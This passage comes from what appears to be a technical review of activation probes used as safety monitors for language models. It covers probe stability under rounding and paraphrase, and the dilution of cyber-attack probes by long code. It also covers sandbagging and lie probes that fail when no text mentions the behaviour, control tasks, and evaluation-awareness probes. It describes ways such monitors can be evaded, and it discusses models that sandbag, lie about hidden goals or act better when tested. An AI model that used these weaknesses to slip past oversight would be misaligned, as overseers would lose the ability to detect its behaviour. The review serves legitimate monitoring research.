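Mahaut and colleagues also found that their probes were robust to paraphrase, but they measured this by the score on a whole dataset. They used a language model to write ten paraphrases of each statement and kept those that a second model judged equivalent, about eight on average. They then built ten versions of the test set, each with one randomly chosen paraphrase per statement, and ran the frozen probes on each version. The area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed between versions.

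The scores for individual facts were much less stable. For many facts the probe gave nearly the same probability to every paraphrase, but for others the standard deviation of the eight probabilities was as high as 0.5. A standard deviation that high means the probe gave about half the wordings a probability near 1 and the rest a probability near 0. The overall score can still stay level because such changes can cancel out across facts.

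Haller and colleagues' AUROCs are also averages over whole datasets, and each altered version has its own probe. A flat line in their plots would show that the probes separate true from false statements equally well overall, but they could still be wrong about different statements in each version. Checking this would require measuring how often the classification of the same statement flips between versions.

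## Probes used as monitors: small numerical changes and large changes of input

A probe that monitors a deployed model can give different answers for identical text. The hardware running the model rounds its calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other prompts the server is handling. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how many individual answers change for this reason, using 768 probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters.

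### Same text, different arithmetic

Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors handle prompts in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which they add numbers. The number formats bfloat16 and float16 take half the memory of float32 but round more coarsely.

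Khatri trained the probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or to detect spam text messages. A third were linear, and the rest were small neural networks. Khatri trained each probe with a batch size of 4 and one number format, then tested it with other batch sizes and formats. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of its length, in no consistent direction.

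For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and in 74 per cent of them it did not change at all. Khatri also compared individual verdicts from probes on the final layer and found that 0.076 per cent of them changed. In float32, changing only the batch size did not alter any verdicts.

Rounding can change the classification only of examples already very close to the threshold, and these tasks had few of them. Average accuracy at the prompt was between 85 and 99 per cent. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their data is harder and they need low false-alarm rates. The batch sizes, 4 to 16, were also small for a commercial service. Khatri excluded Gemma-3-4B in float16 because the model produced activations too large for that format to represent.

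### When the generated text diverges

Probes that read the model's own output were less stable. The models in this study always chose the most probable next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change the choice, and the model continues from different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of prompts, and by the twentieth token 25 per cent of the outputs differed. The same change altered only 0.14 per cent of verdicts from probes that read the prompt. A choice among roughly 100,000 tokens is more likely to be close than a choice between two classes.

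The table gives the share of verdicts that changed between two runs, pooled over all changes of batch size and format. "Diverged" means the two runs produced different tokens at one or more of the four recorded steps.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same text | Diverged text | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
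| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The rates in the "diverged" column rise partly because only a third of the outputs that eventually diverged had done so by the fifth token. If the others flipped as rarely as matching texts, the flip rate among those that had already diverged was about 11 per cent, not far below the rate at the twentieth token.

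Khatri concludes that the probe is robust but its input is not. This fairly describes the rounding, but the labels concern the review or message in the prompt, so the correct answer stays the same whatever the model writes next. The flip rate of 12.9 per cent therefore also shows that the probe is unstable when the text changes. To avoid these flips, Khatri suggests using software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

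### Why accuracy hides the flips

Verdicts that flip from right to wrong offset those that flip from wrong to right when accuracy is calculated, as they did for the weak probe in the earlier worked example. At the twentieth token, 2.76 per cent of verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points. On average, about 1.5 per cent of verdicts flipped in one direction and 1.2 per cent in the other.

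For examples close to the threshold, we would expect flips to correct about as many errors as they cause, because a probe that is 90 per cent accurate overall may classify only about half of these examples correctly.

Flips also cancel out more as their number grows. Each comparison had an average of 935 test examples, which implies less than one flip at the prompt and about 26 at the twentieth token. A single flip has nothing to cancel it, but if 25 flips are each equally likely to correct or introduce an error, the expected size of the net change is about four examples. This helps explain why accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at the twentieth token.

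The same problem affects comparisons between whole models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressing a language model can change many of its answers while leaving its accuracy similar. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12 per cent of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54 per cent from wrong to right. In a larger set of 1,707 comparisons, 145 showed no change in accuracy, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

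Singh also shows how the flip rate determines the size of test set needed to establish that accuracy has barely changed. For an 80 per cent chance of showing that two accuracies differ by less than m, when they are in fact equal, the number of examples is about

n = 6.18 × F / m²,

where F is the share of examples on which only one of the two is right. For a yes-or-no probe, this is the flip rate. With F = 0.0276 and m = 0.01, n is about 1,700, nearly twice the average test set in Khatri's study.

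Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement example by example, along with the batch size and number format. In the pooled results, AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points and the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate by at most 0.34, so an operator who cares only about the total number of detections would notice little difference. Agreement matters more to someone who must reproduce or justify a decision about a particular message. It cannot replace accuracy, because it does not reveal errors that a probe makes consistently.

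### Different edits favour different designs

A probe's stability under rounding is little evidence that it will be stable when the text changes. The same probes can even rank in opposite orders under two patterns of typing error. David and colleagues compared several probe designs for detecting malicious prompts, first with the same few edits per message as before, and then with a typo in every second word. The table shows how far the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell.

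| Probe | A few edits, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Averaging over the whole message reduces the effect of a few damaged tokens, but it cannot avoid errors spread throughout the message. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, so it can rely more on the undamaged tokens.

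David and colleagues also trained the linear probe on messages with random combinations of edits. This cut its loss under the first kind of edit from 12.0 to 3.7 points without reducing its detection rate on clean messages, but some loss remained even on kinds of edit it had seen in training. Changing the source of the messages had a much larger effect than the typos. The ordinary linear probe caught 97.4 per cent of malicious prompts in the original test. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets from training, it caught an average of 38.9 per cent in seven of them, even though they reset the threshold for each dataset.

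### From short prompts to very long ones

Added length can make a probe fail even when the request is unchanged. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-attack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. The test sets included short attacks, attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation, and attacks placed before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless sets included ordinary coding requests, security questions that resembled attacks, conversations about security, and coding requests with whole code repositories attached. The prompts with repositories attached averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

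| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

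Averaging the token scores fails when harmless tokens vastly outnumber the attack's tokens. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that score +4 each, and harmless code scores −1 per token. The attack alone averages +4. With 900,000 tokens of code attached, the average falls to −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe can give the attack more weight, but its weights still add up to one across the prompt, so a very large number of small weights on the code can together outweigh the attack.

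Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution, but a long prompt creates many more chances for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 59 per cent of the time. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

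For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This gives one unusual token less influence and prevents distant code from diluting the score. The automated search, which used a language model to write and revise about 2,500 designs, also produced a method based on maximum scores. Both designs first pass the activations through a small neural network, so neither is a linear probe.

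The linear probe may have been at a disadvantage, since Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a separate collection of public datasets, their linear probe did much worse than an earlier study's logistic regression. But poor training cannot explain why the linear probe missed 99 per cent of long attacks but only 14 per cent of short ones. The attention probe had nearly the same problem.

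Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The new designs gave most of the benefit without those extra resources, but the selected probe still missed 26 per cent of the attacks that developed over several turns. Kramár and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of prompts, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

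### Removing the text that gives the answer away

The failures on long prompts came mainly from how the probes combined tokens, but a probe can also fail because it relies on text that explicitly mentions the behaviour it should detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Such text included system prompts, which can instruct the model to behave this way, and written reasoning, in which the model may describe what it is doing. Filtering out these tokens reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

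The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. A sandbagging probe could therefore score well when the text mentioned the behaviour but perform close to chance when it did not. Rerunning the original transcripts at another batch size would not reveal this weakness, because they would still contain those mentions.

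*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes of malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. As with the early-layer city probes on negated statements, an AUROC that low means the ranking is largely reversed, so some other difference between the prompts must have pushed the scores in the opposite direction.

Other probes for harmful requests seem to detect something beyond individual words, but not reliably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes trained on a base model and tested them on two of its successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. AUROC stayed similar, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The probes also beat a classifier based on words alone when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent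 set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that probes can work without textual clues. They trained probes on about 153,000 examples of true and false statements by AI assistants, mostly ones that a reader could check against the rest of the conversation, and tested the probes on statements that a reader could not check this way. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probe designs, including an average of linear probes from several layers, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, false answers on these subjects may share official phrases, so the test does not fully rule out textual clues.

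A second test controlled the wording more tightly. Two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. A non-linear probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Differences left by fine-tuning could have raised this score, but the probe also worked within single models, where it distinguished denials of a model's real goal from denials of goals it did not have. Here the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. Seven of the eight came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), where the median balanced accuracy of earlier kinds of detector fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained lies.

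The exception was a model trained to underperform at mathematics, on which the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming, in which case its denial is not a lie. But the example is also textual evidence of the behaviour, so the improvement is equally consistent with a probe that works only when the text contains such evidence.

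## Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers use selectivity to check whether a probe could have memorised its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the measure in experiments on grammar.

### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. They call predicting these tags a control task. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to identify the word from its activation and memorise its tag.

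A probe that gets 97 per cent of real tags and 95 per cent of random tags right has a selectivity of 2 percentage points, the difference between the two, and memorisation could explain nearly all of its success. If it got only 60 per cent of the random tags right, its selectivity would be 37 points, and memorisation would be a much less likely explanation.

The main experiment used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. It compared a linear probe with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers.

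| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | Default (1,000 units each) | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
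| Linear | Limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default neural networks are only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but more than 20 points more accurate on the random tags, so their small advantage on the real tags may come from their greater capacity. Even the linear probe memorised the random tags of most words. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real tags, but low selectivity does not prove that it did.

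Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers in a probe to zero during training. It was the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes, so Hewitt and Liang tested whether it also prevented memorisation. Dropout made the neural network probes slightly less selective, probably because it discourages a probe from learning details that do not recur in the test set, but the random tags do recur there.

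Limiting hidden layers to ten units raised selectivity more effectively. It leaves the probe less room to store a separate tag for each word. With one hidden layer, it lowered accuracy on random tags by 12.2 points and on real tags by only 0.1. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity at some settings. The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how well a probe can memorise. The linear probe limited to ten dimensions and the network with one ten-unit hidden layer both have about 10,700 weights, but the network learned far more of the random tags.

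Raising a probe's selectivity can lower its accuracy on harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. The control task gave each distinct word a fixed rule, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer found the right word 92.3 per cent of the time and had a selectivity of −0.7 points, while a simpler bilinear probe had an accuracy of 89.0 per cent and a selectivity of 6.6 points. Adjusting the network raised its selectivity to 6.2 points and lowered its accuracy to 90.5 per cent. These selectivities are not comparable with those for parts of speech, because a choice among three rules is easier to memorise than a choice among 45 tags.

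### Comparing two layers

Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. Hewitt and Liang trained the same linear probe on both of ELMo's context-sensitive layers and on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. The accuracy on random tags can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
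| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes use the word as a clue to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. But the second layer's lead in selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on random tags. That lower score shows that words are harder to identify from the second layer, not that parts of speech are easier to read there.

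The table also suggests that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since a random tag is a function of the word and activations contain information about the word. If only the probe could learn a control task, the same probe should learn the random tags equally well from any activations, but its accuracy ranges from 65.2 to 75.7 per cent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which uses prompts to extract tags from a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

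### The reply from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a tag T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the second quantity directly, but a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper limit:

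cross-entropy = H(T | R) + average KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Apart from sampling error, H(T) minus the cross-entropy therefore cannot exceed the mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. H(T) was 3.61 bits in the English data, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would show that the activations contain at least 3.11 bits of information about the tag. A cross-entropy of 0.23 bits would raise this minimum to 3.38 bits.

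On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe reads the representation or learns the task. A probe that memorises each word's usual tag still needs the activation to identify the word, and the word's identity gives information about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity gives higher scores to probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any new word. Real tagging is more complicated because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

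The two papers also disagree about one kind of error. Hewitt and Liang's network probe often labelled a singular name ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, while their linear probe did so less often. They suggest that the network combined separate clues about plurals and names, so its answers reflected the model's representation less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network was more accurate overall and that the remedy for such errors is a better probe.

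As Pimentel and colleagues prove, their argument also implies that activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, provided that different sentences always produce different activations. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the activations. This is true of any network that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one, so mutual information cannot show what training has achieved. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, though they do not define a measure of this. Their conclusion partly restores the case for simple probes, whose accuracy is at least a rough measure of ease.

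They compared activations from BERT, another language model, with fastText vectors instead of using random tags. A word's fastText vector is the same in every context. In English, probes given the fastText vector left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and probes given the BERT activation left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8 per cent. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, by up to 12.2 per cent. In theory BERT should never do worse, because its activations also identify the word, so the negative gains must come from imperfect probes. Unlike selectivity, this comparison measures how much information context adds to a word's identity.

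*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent ways to select a probe, provided the control is random.

### Charging a probe for the data it needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A confident, correct probe makes the message short, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

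One method, the online code, does this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum covers all later labels, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

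Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. One probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on the first ten. Its code length is 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. Another still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after ten labels, but gives correct labels a probability of 0.99 after fifty. Its code length is 10 + 40 + 50 × 0.0145, or about 51 bits. The second probe is better in the end, but its code is about twice as long because it needs more data.

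The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. A weight needs fewer bits if its exact value matters little, so this method favours probes that can be described briefly.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

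| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, encoding takes about 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.54 per random tag, a fivefold difference, while the accuracies are much closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity is negative, but the random tags still need a much longer code. The variational code gave similar results. It also removed unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

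Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

By code length, part of speech is easier to extract from layer 1, which agrees with the small difference in accuracy but not with selectivity. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, and the gap between the code lengths for random and real tags is also wider there (602 against 419). This is mainly because the random tags are harder to learn from layer 2. The code length for the real tags is therefore more direct evidence of which layer makes part of speech easier to extract.

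Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.8 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for a version with random weights above the word embeddings, but the online code was 53 per cent longer for the random version. However, a short code can also result from an easily read correlate of the target, so description length does not identify which attribute the probe detects.

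### Adapting the control to the shortcut

Barez and colleagues present control tasks as a standard check on probes, but recent studies have had to adapt them to other tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies directions that, when added to a model's activations, make it perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. To test whether the answer was already readable from the activations, Nadaf trained neural-network probes on 12 tasks in six models and counted a success when the correct answer was among a probe's top ten guesses. Because a probe could use the distribution of answers as a shortcut, Nadaf also trained control probes on the same answers randomly reassigned to different inputs.

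On a task that asked for the colour of an object, the probes on all six models scored between 0.82 and 0.88, while the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well by listing the most frequent ones and ignoring the object. Nadaf therefore rejected all six results despite the high probe scores. Some results on other tasks clearly passed the control. When the task was to give a word's first letter, a probe on one Gemma model scored 0.91 and its control scored 0.35.

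Nadaf tested the probes on inputs absent from training, so these controls could not succeed by memorising inputs, as Hewitt and Liang's could. The controls measured how accurate a probe could be using only the frequency of the answers. The cut-off for accepting a result was a selectivity of 0.05, which is small for this amount of data. A held-out fifth of the 85 objects is 17 objects, so one object changes accuracy by about 0.06, and results near the cut-off are weak evidence either way.

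A control task can also be easier than the real one. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during the models' training. Two of their 12 properties were dependency length, the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and dependency depth, the number of such links between a word and the root of its sentence. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the models trained but was negative at every point in both models. The random labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify, while the real labels depended heavily on the rest of the sentence. Negative selectivity here means that the real property was harder to read than a word's identity, and the probes may still have detected it.

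The same study shows how selectivity can be too high. For five of the properties, the probes had to predict numerical statistics about how often words and short sequences occur. Wang and colleagues scored these predictions by R², which is zero for always predicting the average and negative for doing worse. The test set contained only words and sequences absent from training, so the control probes could not use memorized values, and their R² was negative. Subtracting this negative score raised selectivity above the probe's own score. For example, if a probe scored 0.5 and its control scored −0.2, selectivity would be 0.7. In such cases, the probe's own score is more informative.

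Position can be another shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and copied each into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to predict which activations would lead to the correct answer. Earlier activations did so more often, so a probe could do well by estimating an activation's position in the reasoning. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can identify position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests how much each position's success rate helps the probe.

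For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. The controls reached 0.615 and 0.552, so position explains only a small part of the result. But shuffling labels at a given position also mixes easy and hard questions. A probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones would beat this control without detecting anything about the particular activation. Shuffling labels within each question would test whether this is happening.

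*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied tasks in which the correct label changes along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Each control gave one sequence the complete series of labels from another, which preserved the order of the labels and any link between position and label. The control probes were no more accurate than a guess based on position (about 50 per cent on the odd-or-even task), while the real probes were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time.

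### Baselines built from the text

A text-only classifier can test for shortcuts that can go undetected with random labels. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer was right 66.9 per cent of the time, and a rule based only on the last word before the verb was right 84.7 per cent. The probe reached about 93 per cent, so the one-word rule achieved most of the probe's improvement over always choosing the more common answer.

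*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) builds a stronger baseline for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. Such a probe compares those questions with a set the model has not seen, so it can use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun therefore gives the baseline classifier the average word embedding, short letter sequences, features such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. Braun also runs the whole procedure with random labels.

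Subtracting this baseline can still mislead. In simulations where the model had seen neither set, a test based on the largest difference between probe and baseline gave false positives 3 per cent of the time when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the activations, and 99 per cent of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0 per cent and the probe looked better by comparison. This difference is therefore meaningful only if the text-only classifier is fitted about as well as the probe.

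Braun then tested how accuracy changed from layer to layer, which cancels out a constant baseline. On real models, this method needed a further correction for differences in the text, and that correction was very uncertain. Including the uncertainty raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Probes for arbitrary combinations

Linear probes can read many properties that a model has no obvious reason to represent. In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reported that probes can often read the XOR of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of the features is true. For example, the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the text ends in 'banana'" is true for true statements that don't end in "banana" and false statements that do.

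This is surprising because representing two features separately is not enough to let a linear probe read their XOR. If a and b are each 0 or 1, the XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs, so the activations must contain something more than the two features. It seems unlikely that the model learned to store each XOR separately, since the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. XORs may instead become readable by accident. A comment on the post suggests that neurons that respond to both features might respond less to one when the other is present.

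A small example shows why this would be enough. The XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe needs access to the product ab. Suppose three numbers in the activation are a, b and a − 0.2ab, the last because the response to a is weaker when b is true. Then

b − 9a + 10(a − 0.2ab) = a + b − 2ab,

and a linear probe can compute the XOR exactly. It needs weights of −9 and 10 to do so, whereas reading a alone needs a single weight of 1.

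*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar difference in a toy network. The squared weights add up to about 46 for a probe for one feature and about 267 for a probe for the XOR of that feature with another. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour the basic feature.

This matters when a and the XOR of a and b have the same labels in training, as they do if b is always 0. On new data where b is 1, their labels are opposite, so a probe that learned the XOR would be wrong every time. The city probes from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed in this way on negated statements. A city and country are associated when a plain statement about them is true or a negated one is false, so association is the XOR of truth and negation. Representing this combination is useful to the model because association helps it predict text.

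### Real but wrong attributes

Selectivity compares the target property only with arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues overstate the case when they write that high selectivity shows that a representation genuinely encodes the target. Wang and colleagues subtract a control but acknowledge that the directions their probes find can still include correlates of the target. A probe that detected association instead of truth would still do far better on the real city labels than on random ones. Distinguishing association from truth requires examples in which one changes and the other does not.

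For truth probes, selectivity may provide no information beyond accuracy. If every statement has its own random label, the labels of held-out statements are unpredictable, so any probe's control accuracy is about 50 per cent. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 percentage points. A more useful control would assign labels to something that recurs across statements, such as the country. In the city data, memorising countries would not help a truth probe much, because each country is about as common in false statements as in true ones.

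Selectivity also doesn't measure how well a probe works on data from other distributions, since both accuracies used to compute it come from the training distribution. The early-layer city probes, which failed on negated statements, would have had nearly the maximum selectivity on plain ones.

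## How much a probe depends on the prompts and labels used to build it

Researchers usually measure selectivity for one choice of prompts and real labels, but other choices are often just as reasonable. Two researchers who want to detect the same property may therefore build different probes. To measure stability under changes in construction, researchers compare two such probes' answers to the same input, or compare the probes' directions. A flip rate does not measure this stability, because it compares one probe's answers to two versions of an input. Two probes could each give the same answer to every paraphrase of a statement and still disagree with each other about half the statements.

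Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this second kind of stability in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers want to detect this awareness because test results are misleading if a model behaves better during tests.

### Thirty-six ways to build one probe

The usual method takes the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts explicitly framed as evaluations and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each with the same task framed once as a test and once as a request from a user. Researchers then apply the direction to other prompts at every layer. The studies that Noël examines report the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so the score runs from 0 to 0.5. Of the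 two studies that compared this score across models of different sizes, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that larger models scored higher, while Manek (2026) found that they scored lower.

Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, keeping the task text identical. This gave 36 directions for each model, all tested on the same 400 prompts. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models when the evaluation framing stayed the same (an oversight team is monitoring the session) and only the deployment framing changed. The correlation is with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

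| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appears to grow with model size under the first deployment framing but to shrink under the third. The negative correlation comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Across all 36 pairs of framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 of them.

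A correlation with model size based on four models can easily change sign by chance. For each of the six evaluation framings, the correlation was positive with some deployment framings and negative with others, a pattern that Noël calculates pure noise would produce 83 per cent of the time. A better test splits the 400 test prompts into halves and measures the trend with size separately on each. Across the 36 pairs of framings, the trends in the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of prompts, so the effect of a framing is largely repeatable. However, both halves use the same four models, so a repeatable trend could still come from peculiarities of those models and have little to do with size.

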